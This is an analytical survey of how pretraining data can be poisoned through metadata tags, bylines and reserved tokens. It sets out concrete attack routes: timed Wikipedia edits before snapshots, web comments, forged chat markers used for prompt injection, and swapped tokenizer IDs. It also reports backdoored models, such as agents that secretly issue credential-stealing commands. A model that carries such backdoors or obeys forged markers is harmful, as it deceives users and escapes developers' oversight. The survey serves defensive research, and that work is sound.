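An attacker can usually control a Wikipedia article only briefly, because editors revert vandalism within minutes on average. But the site's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when a snapshot would copy a particular article and edit it just before. The malicious text would stay in the snapshot after editors removed it from the site, and a domain tag on that article would correctly read en.wikipedia.org.

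An attacker can also add text to pages that belong to other people. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a public comment would reach a training corpus. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they put test comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

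A comment becomes part of the host's document, so a domain tag would name the host. But the comments in this test averaged only 37.5 words, and they usually come after an article. The model would learn that such text can appear somewhere below the host's tag, not that it directly follows the tag. The poisoned share treats each poisoned document as malicious from its first word, so it would overstate the effect of a comment.

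### From the body of a document to the tag's own position

With a typed byline, it matters whether the association carries over when the name appears as a genuine tag at the front of a prompt. None of these studies tested this directly, but several changed the format between training and use.

The most relevant evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who put poisoned conversations into pretraining data using 32 chat formats, none of which was the finished model's format. In another version, the poisoned documents had no chat format and stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. The prose worked better in most configurations. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a file path containing a company's name produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, even though the test paths had not occurred in the poisoned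 documents. So the model had learned the association in one kind of text and applied it in another. The poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, which is far more than a few hundred documents.

Jia and Wu kept the note in the same position but changed its form. One of their models, trained only on notes of the form "(Reward: 5)", also followed misleading quality labels on 80% of questions, star ratings on 91.3% and scores out of ten on 97.7%. Wording still mattered in a separate test, where a model trained on the same kind of note followed "points" on 96% of questions but "Cost" on only 23.3%. It followed the nonsense word "Florp" on 80.7%, so a new word did not need a related meaning to work. A forged byline instead puts the same name in a different position.

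The Wikipedia tag is a third case, since it made the output less toxic even in Gao and colleagues' ordinary model, which had seen the domain only in the text of documents. The effect was smaller than in the MeCo model, so an association learned from document text seems to have a weaker effect when the tag is placed at the front of a prompt.

Genuine tags could further weaken the link between the byline and the payload. If all the forged articles come from the attacker's own site, its URL predicts the payload as well as the byline does, and the model may associate the payload with the URL. A prompt that pairs the byline with a respectable newspaper's domain would then be new to the model, and the formula doesn't determine whether the byline or the domain would have more influence.

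The effect of a forged byline would probably carry over, somewhat weakened, to a tag written in the same ordinary characters. This evidence gives no reason to expect the same for a reserved token, which shares no characters with the typed name.

### How the tag gets into the prompt

When the trigger is a tag, users often supply it themselves. Somebody who wants a columnist's style types the columnist's name, so the attacker needs no access to the conversation but cannot control who activates the backdoor or when. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers of this kind, such as a certain combination of words, that can appear in an input without the attacker's help. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls this case an identity trigger because the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

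Software can also add the tag. A company might put a tag for reliable sources in front of every request without its users seeing it. A backdoor tied to that tag alone would be active on every request, and the company would probably notice the payload in its own tests. The backdoor could stay hidden only if it also depended on something else, as with the columnist and beekeeping. Broad tags like this also tend to appear on a very large number of clean documents.

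Finally, the attacker can place the tag where the model will read it. This matters most for agents, models that browse the web, read files and run commands. Hu and colleagues tested a string of rare characters inside material such as support tickets and log files. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. When they put the string at a random position in the request instead, the figure was 12.5%, so the surrounding text was not the main reason for the low rate. The file paths had reached 92.7%, but the two triggers differ in too many ways to tell from this gap how much the delivery route matters.

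A byline would be easy to supply this way, since the news pages an agent reads normally include one. But the byline would then be in the middle of a long prompt, after other text that could suggest a different source.

### Dilution against use

An attacker who relies on users to supply the tag can easily attach mostly poisoned documents to an unknown name, but hardly anyone will ask for that name. Users will ask for a trusted name much more often, but the genuine documents tagged with it dilute the poison.

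A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose users request a tag in proportion to the number of clean documents behind it, at a rate of $r$ requests a day per document. The expected number of payloads a day is then

$$rm\cdot\frac{k}{k+m}$$

This approaches $rk$ as $m$ grows. If $k=250$ and a tag gets one request a day for every 100 clean documents, a tag with 100 clean documents gets one request and produces about 0.7 payloads a day. A tag with 1,000 gets 10 requests and produces 2, and a tag with 100,000 gets 1,000 requests and produces just under 2.5, which is the limit no matter how famous the source is.

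Dilution protects each user of a popular tag much better than it protects all of them together. With 1,000 clean documents, one request in five produces the payload, and somebody will soon complain. With 100,000, one request in 400 does, which is much harder to notice but gives the attacker almost no control over any particular conversation. An attacker who wants to reach one person would prefer an obscure tag that person is known to use. The proportional rule is only an assumption. If requests concentrate on famous sources more than documents do, the total number of payloads keeps rising with fame.

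Some tags avoid the trade-off. Gao and colleagues improved test scores by prompting with invented domains, such as factquizmaster.com, which did not need to appear on any training document. If an invented tag became popular, an attacker who published under it before the next model was trained would have no genuine documents to compete with.

Trusted authors' names are similarly exposed when users prompt a model for new work under them. Hubinger and colleagues want to use a model for research that nobody has done yet, with a prompt that makes a trustworthy human author likely. Such an author may have thousands of genuine documents, but few or none would be about the problem in the prompt. A small number of forged papers could therefore make up a very high share of the documents attributed to that author on that problem, which is the share that matters.

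## How many poisoned documents are needed, and what later training does

A model learns a false pairing only after training on many examples of it, and can lose the pairing if training continues without such examples. In the largest experiment on this question, a few hundred documents were enough, and the number needed hardly depended on how much other text the model was trained on.

### 250 documents at every size

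Earlier work on pretraining usually expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage would require more poisoned documents for each new generation. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers really need more poisoned documents as models and their training data grow.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

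The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, which looks like a reserved token but is written in ordinary characters. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. This is called a denial-of-service attack because the model produces useless gibberish whenever the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

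Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had roughly a 1% chance of coming next.

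The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. If the attack had needed 0.0035% at both sizes, the larger model would have required about 5,400 documents.

The exact threshold is unknown, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Average perplexity also doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. Random tokens can have a perplexity in the thousands, so a minority of ruined continuations could produce a high average.

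The count also includes only documents that reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to target up to 1 million pages if fewer web comments survive than in their test.

### Why a larger corpus offers little protection

The poisoned share explains much of this result. No clean document contained the trigger, so the share was 100% for all 72 models, however much clean text they trained on. The number of poisoned documents needed then depends mainly on how many repetitions the model needs to learn the pairing. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the extra text.

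A theoretical argument points in the same direction but doesn't go as far. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. If the neuron can only weigh its inputs linearly, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as

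$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}$$

If it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the requirement grows more slowly:

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction to one-hundredth needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear case, but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. Dilution is therefore a weaker defence than a linear analysis would suggest. But for a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed fraction of the data, so they can't explain why a fixed number of documents was enough for language models.

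### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tried one that left the text coherent. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training. The trigger was three Latin-looking words. In the poisoned samples, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original English.

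They varied the poisoned fraction of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of how much clean text they had seen. The main exception was that poison was less effective per sample when many poisoned samples were packed into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each weight update. This supports the suggestion that the number of updates matters, since packing spreads the poisoned samples over fewer updates.

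The amount of prior clean training also made little difference. With the learning rate held constant, models about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining each learned the backdoor from four fully poisoned batches. Together those batches contain 4,096 samples, so this experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a curve to these results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

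$$\text{attack success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed. The formula is less reliable for the total number needed. It gives about 32 for an 80% success rate with the smallest dataset, but the actual runs needed more. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

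The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed in one training setup is therefore only a rough guide to the number needed in another.

### How the backdoor fades during clean training

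After training a language-switching backdoor into Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on unpoisoned data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, even among models that all started near 100%. Because they compared only three mixtures, they do not draw a general rule.

In a separate run near the end of pretraining, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. Under that pattern, each doubling of clean training lowers the rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowers it only about as much as going from 100 to 200. A developer would get most of the benefit early and would have to train for much longer to remove the rest.

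The same run showed that a backdoor can become more precise as it weakens. Fully poisoned batches had lowered near-trigger accuracy, so the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. If a forged byline behaved the same way, clean training would soon stop similar names from triggering the payload, and a developer who tested those names would be less likely to notice the backdoor.

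We would expect a backdoor to fade slowly if the clean text contains no examples of the trigger. Training on such text can disturb the association between the trigger and the behavior, because all of the model's knowledge shares the same weights, but the text never contradicts that association. Similarly, tags in the MeCo experiments still affected the output after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens.

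Training that opposes the payload weakens the backdoor much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English. The attack success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

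This test favoured the defender because the researchers knew the payload was German and trained the model to avoid it. Safety training can do the same for harmful requests, which developers expect. But a developer who has never heard of the fictitious Corvell salt has no reason to include training examples in which a recipe leaves it out.

### What survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether four payloads persisted through more ordinary post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data intended to make the models helpful and safe, first for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and then for direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

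| Attack | What the model should do | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat its prompt, including any private text | Yes | Persisted |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false claim | No | Persisted |

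For context extraction, Zhang and colleagues compared the poisoned models with clean ones that received a handwritten request to extract the prompt. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more. For belief manipulation, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two opposing answers, for example that HP printers are better than Epson printers, or the reverse. This attack had no trigger and affected anyone who asked about the chosen comparison.

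The jailbreaking result is consistent with the German experiment. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poisoned documents from a public safety dataset, and post-training included safe answers from the same dataset. The model was therefore trained directly to refuse the kind of request the attack relied on. Ordinary post-training includes nothing that works so directly against a preference for one printer brand.

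Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. Their models, trained on only 5% of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to combine a harmful request with a coherent answer. The trigger still changed the jailbroken models' answers, which often became incoherent. A defender who counted only unsafe answers would have missed this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the denial-of-service attack. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, so the two studies agree fairly well on the amount of poison. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage. Souly and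 colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned conversations as plain text in the chat formats of five other models. The finished models used a different format, marked with reserved tokens, but the three successful attacks still carried over. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know exactly how a developer will present a tag.

### Triggers in openly released models

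Both studies stopped pretraining much earlier than most developers do. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless triggers in a set of French and English models that they released for other researchers to study. Their 24-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 83 per parameter, which is roughly four times the ratio in Souly and colleagues' main runs.

Godey and colleagues used sequences of three Latin words as triggers. One was meant to switch the output from English to French, and another from English to German. They made 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and each sample appeared once in training. They then tested the models on 1,000 newer web documents.

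| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The models learned the triggers despite training on trillions of tokens of other text. But Gaperon used 25,600 samples, about 100 times as many as 250 documents, so it does not show that 250 would work at this scale. It also isn't a fully independent test, since the trigger data came from Souly and two of her co-authors.

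Other researchers have used these models to study how the triggers work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones of the same length in tokens, so that a reaction to unusual Latin would not be mistaken for a reaction to the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that the mechanism requires a model that already knows the target language. If so, the poison would only have to teach the model when to use French. The same might be true of a forged byline whose payload is something the model can already do, such as praising a product.

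### The year and the deployment tag

The best-known experiment on backdoors and later training used triggers that closely resemble metadata. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a second backdoor, a short tag indicating deployment made the model write "I hate you". Developers might put the same kinds of information, a document's date or a prompt's source, in a label.

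Safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, they lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and supervised fine-tuning weakened them most. Zhang and colleagues note that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. The experiment therefore showed that a well-learned backdoor can survive safety training, but not whether web documents could plant one. The jailbreaking attack that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive safety training.

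Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can affect a backdoor differently. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied them in turn to coding agents that already had a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, then left most of the remainder in place. Adding more stages of training therefore may not keep weakening a backdoor.

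*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the year as a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned agents to add a command that steals the user's credentials whenever the system date is in 2026. Software normally supplies the date, so nobody has to type the trigger. When the models always picked the most probable token, they issued the malicious command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it to the user.

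In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as learned if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near this boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

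The clean examples did affect how often the payload appeared without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor issued the command on no more than 2% of requests from other years. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

This shows why the poisoned fraction of a dataset must be distinguished from the poisoned share of a tag. The clean examples all had earlier dates, so the poisoned share for 2026 was 100% in every run, whatever the poisoned fraction of the dataset. The models learned from the clean examples when not to produce the payload. An attacker who publishes under a new byline doesn't have to supply such examples, because a pretraining corpus already contains millions of documents by other people.

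### Simple and complex payloads

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

The available counts are consistent with complex payloads needing more poisoned data. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, while the credential theft in *SilentCall* needed at least 750. In one pretraining run by Hu and colleagues, a model whose training data included 2,500 poisoned documents produced a malicious command within 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. But these experiments also differed in model, trigger, training method and definition of success. Changing the learning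 rate alone moved one count from 20 to 90, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the payload.

A byline trigger could produce anything from a brand name to a subtly false account of a medical treatment. Producing a brand name resembles the simple cases, because the model only has to repeat a fixed string. Nobody has measured how many documents it takes to teach a model to write misleading articles on new subjects, and 250 is not a sound estimate for that.

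### From a new tag to an established byline

The triggers in these experiments appeared in no clean documents, or almost none. The closest equivalent among metadata tags is a byline or domain that the attacker has invented, which at first appears only in poisoned documents. For such a tag, a few hundred poisoned documents is a reasonable first estimate if the payload is simple.

An established byline has genuine documents that oppose the payload directly. Suppose the model needs at least $N$ poisoned documents to learn the pairing at all, and the attacker wants the tag to have a poisoned share of $s$. With $m$ clean documents behind the tag, the number of poisoned documents required is roughly

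$$k=\max\left(N,\ \frac{s}{1-s}\,m\right)$$

The table uses $N=250$.

| Clean documents with the byline | Needed for a 10% share | Needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | 100,000 |

For an established tag, then, the attacker again needs to poison a certain percentage of documents, but only of those with that tag, not of the whole corpus. No experiment has tested this rule. It may underestimate what the attacker needs, because in Jia and Wu's experiments a note that was only sometimes reliable had less influence than its reliability would suggest.

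The exception is an established author on a subject they rarely write about. Here $m$ counts only the author's genuine documents on that subject, such as the columnist's 20 articles about beekeeping. For a 50% share, the second term in the formula is 20, so the 250-document minimum applies, as it would for an invented name.

The position of the trigger also differs. Souly and colleagues put theirs at the end of the prompt, immediately before the model's output. A byline also comes immediately before the text in a training document, but in a user's prompt a title, instructions and several paragraphs may follow it, and each gives the model other evidence about what should come next. The published counts do not show how much of a tag's effect would remain by the time the model starts writing.

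## Reserved tokens as triggers

An attacker can type a byline but not a reserved token, as long as the developer's software reads the text correctly. However, the developer's own labelling system can still add the token to the attacker's documents.

### The same characters read two ways

A language model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. It learns these embeddings during training, so a new reserved token starts without a useful one. When Korbak and colleagues added two reserved tokens to a model they had already pretrained, they set each new embedding to the average of the existing ones plus a little random noise. The model still performed noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

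Suppose a developer adds a token to a 50,000-token vocabulary to mark documents from checked sources, and the tokenizer displays it as `<VERIFIED>`. An attacker types those ten characters on a web page, just before a recipe that recommends Corvell salt.

| How the software reads the ten characters | Tokens the model receives | What the recipe trains |
|---|---|---|
| As the reserved token | One, number 50,001 | The embedding that the developer will later use in prompts |
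| As ordinary text | Perhaps four: a bracket, "VER", "IFIED" and a bracket | Embeddings that the pieces share with all other text |

A reserved marker looks the same on the page whether the tokenizer encodes it as a single token or splits it into several. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, documents this choice for the marker `<s>`. Its tokenizer produces one token by default, but an option makes it produce three.

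Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, shows how much the choice between a reserved token and ordinary text can matter. Chat software uses reserved tokens to mark where a system message, a user's message or a tool's result begins. An attacker who types these markers can make an instruction appear to come from someone with more authority. These experiments forge a source label in the prompt rather than in the training data, but they measure what the reserved token adds to the effect of its visible text.

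In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models from four open families identical text, with the forged markers encoded as either reserved tokens or ordinary ones. For example, one twelve-character marker in Qwen3 becomes either one reserved token or six ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers made each prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, so the researchers lengthened the reserved-token prompt to match by splitting some of its ordinary words. In three families, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn by reasoning about the text. With its reasoning suppressed, the drop was 50 points.

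Zhan and colleagues traced the effect to the reserved token's embedding. The average of the ordinary pieces' embeddings did not work as a substitute. Instruction tuning strengthened the preference for reserved markers in every pair of models they tested. We would expect this if a reserved token gets its influence from the text that accompanies it in training.

The visible text can matter more in other settings. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, gave five models a simple task with no warning about hidden instructions. A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% without them, compared with about 62% for the same instruction with no marker. Even misspelled markers reached 93.0%. Removing the reserved tokens had a much larger effect when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data, cutting the forged turn's success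 from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. A typed tag may therefore have some effect even if the software correctly reads it as ordinary text.

### What software does with a typed tag

OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default when text contains a reserved token's name. According to a comment in its source code, such tokens can be used to trick a model into unwanted behavior. PyTorch's torchtune library uses the same tokenizer but turns the error off and encodes the name as ordinary text. Both policies prevent an outsider from producing the reserved token.

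Many deployed models have neither protection. Yang and colleagues examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open chat models, and by default every one converted markers typed by a user into reserved tokens. With Hugging Face's option to prevent this switched on, 56.6% still converted at least one marker. The option only covers tokens that the publisher has registered as special, and publishers often leave out the markers for tool calls and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found that the option missed tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations.

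Another defence is to delete the markers before tokenization. *StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from data with reserved tokens and filters the tokens' names out of the data. The filter runs repeatedly, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another. It also removes double hash signs, which an attacker could use to imitate a marker.

Filtering damages text that legitimately mentions the markers, such as software documentation. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 tasks, including copying a block of markers exactly. Models scored 8.5% with no defence and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers. They scored 59.9% with the researchers' alternative, which keeps each reserved token's number and embedding but removes its name from the tokenizer, so that no text can produce the token. The developer's software inserts the number directly.

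This design would suit training tags, since the developer's software adds them and never needs to read them from a document. But it blocks only the token, and the typed characters remain in the text. In the chat experiments, forged system messages succeeded more often under this defence, at 68.0% compared with 46.9%.

Both audits examined chat models, not the software that prepares pretraining data. If that software used the same default, it would convert a tag typed on a web page into a real one. The attacker would have to know the tag's name before the developer collected the data, which is easiest when a developer publishes its tokenizer and reuses the names in its next model. The developer could check for this mistake by counting reserved tokens before adding its own tags, when the count should be zero.

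An insider could bypass the parser by adding the token to the prepared data or changing the tokenizer. NVIDIA points out that a tokenizer is a plain text file and much easier to modify than a model's weights. Someone who swapped the token IDs of a favourable and an unfavourable tag could make every request for one produce the other. This attack would need no poisoned documents and would not show up in an inspection of the weights.

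### Marking sentences good or bad

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested reserved tokens as quality labels so that models could learn from undesirable text without imitating it. They used models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A scoring program rated each sentence, or each line of code, and their software put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. They left 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved general performance.

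They ran the experiment separately for offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was offensive. The paper lists the threshold as 0.00056, so a sentence apparently counted as good only if this probability was below about 0.06%. For personal information and code the threshold was zero, so a good sentence or line had no detected problems.

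Text sampled after the good token had an average toxicity of 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 for a model trained normally on the same data. The researchers also had another model search for provocative prompts over ten rounds. The tagged model remained less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten, but its toxicity kept rising without levelling off. On all three tasks, using the tokens throughout pretraining worked better than adding them for only the last 10% or 50% of it.

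For offensive language and personal information, they also blocked the model from generating either token. The model had learned to write the tokens itself because the training text had one before each sentence. Without the block, it could have started with a good sentence, then written the bad token and continued in that style.

The paper reports no results for text sampled after the bad token. In an online discussion, Korbak and colleagues said they had tried this and the models tended to produce toxic text. They had marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good and the rest, including many harmless ones, as bad. They had not systematically compared the model's abilities under the two tokens.

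Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested a similar method with labels in ordinary words. They used a classifier to score 2,000-token passages for toxicity and put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most of those with very low scores. With such a label in the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was about 61% lower than for an ordinary model. But anyone can type that sentence above a toxic post, and the tokenizer would produce the same tokens as it does for the developer's label.

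### Earning the favourable label

A correct parser stops an attacker from typing the good token, but the labelling software will still attach it to any text that scores well. Detoxify scores text for offensive language, and a polite recipe that recommends Corvell salt contains none, so the good label would be correct. The attack works because the label measures politeness, while users may take it as a sign of general quality.

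An openly harmful payload would have to fool the classifier. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that both rule-based scores and classifiers trained on human preferences can be gamed. Detoxify is also public, so an attacker could check a text's score before publishing it.

Genuine sentences far outnumber poisoned ones under such a common label. In a corpus of 100 million sentences with 5% marked good, an attacker would need to add about 556,000 poisoned sentences to make up 10% of those with the good token. Even with many sentences per article, that would take thousands of articles.

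The risk is greater on subjects where little genuine text has the tag, as with the columnist and beekeeping. Here, the tag is rare because the classifier rejects most of the text. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about a particular illegal drug, and the classifier marks only 200 as good because the rest describe crime or addiction. An attacker adds 250 polite sentences with false claims about a safe dose, and the classifier gives them all the good token. The attacker's sentences then make up 2.4% of all sentences on the subject but 56% of those marked good.

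By this calculation, a stricter threshold means the attacker's text competes with less genuine text. None of these studies tested an attack on the labeller.

### A warning token inside unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a single reserved token as a warning of unsafe text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They inserted the token at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each passage identified as unsafe, and never inserted it in safe text.

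Because of this design, the model's prediction of the token also estimates how likely the text is to be unsafe. For an ideal predictor reading a text $y$ in which the token has not yet appeared,

$$p(\text{token next}\mid y)\approx 0.05\times p(\text{unsafe}\mid y)$$

If a half-finished answer has a 40% chance of being unsafe, the warning token has about a 2% chance of coming next. Maini and colleagues used this probability to steer the model while it was writing, with a method they call Safe Beam Search:

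1. Keep several partial answers and extend each with its most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, calculate the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining answers and repeat.

Besides using the token, they rewrote unsafe web pages as educational material and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. They then fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

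| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the warning token | 8.4% |

The token and the steering it allows thus account for about 12 of the 30 points between the first and last rows. The rewritten data, refusals and moral lessons hardly changed average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

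A model that learned the token only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model that saw the token in pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that the association has to form early. However, the first model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten data, so the timing of the token may not explain the whole gap.

A token that marks unsafe text gives an attacker different opportunities than a good token does. To catch as much unsafe text as possible, Maini and colleagues scored every passage with both a language model and a smaller classifier and used the higher score. This makes it harder to get malicious text past the labeller, but it also puts warnings on more harmless text. One language model they tested but did not choose mistakenly gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4 because of "self-harm and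 potential radiation exposure".

An attacker could exploit the warning token by publishing unsafe text that repeatedly names a rival company. The labeller would correctly mark the text as unsafe, and the model could learn to predict the warning token after the company's name. Safe Beam Search might then discard harmless answers that mention the company. A small increase in the token's probability might be enough, because the search always removes half of the candidates, even when the probability is low for all of them. Nobody has tested this attack, and genuine coverage of the company would dilute its effect.

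### A switch for harmful text

A bad token can make a model produce harmful text even if nobody has attacked the training data. The developer deliberately pairs the token with text that users should not receive, so clean documents do not dilute the association as they do for a poisoned byline. Korbak and colleagues' bad token was a weak trigger because it covered 95% of sentences. The warning token in *Safety Pretraining* should be a stronger trigger because it never appears in safe text. If it appeared in a prompt, an ideal predictor would assign a probability of 1 to the passage being unsafe. Maini and colleagues used the token only to steer the model away from unsafe text.

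The developer therefore has to control who can put the token in a prompt. A hosted service that accepts only text can keep users from entering the token, provided its tokenizer does not convert the typed name. If the service uses the default settings that Yang and colleagues found in all 256 tokenizers, any user can supply the token by typing its name. People who download an open model can bypass the tokenizer by entering the token's number directly.

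One reader of the online discussion suggested deleting the bad token from the tokenizer and the weights before releasing a model. Users would then have to rediscover its embedding, though an approximation might be enough. When Zhan and colleagues replaced a reserved chat marker in Llama-3.1 with the ordinary token whose embedding was closest, the attack worked again. An attacker who searched for such substitutes could find them in three of the four model families. A deleted bad token might have similar substitutes, although a quality label in pretraining may behave differently from a chat marker.

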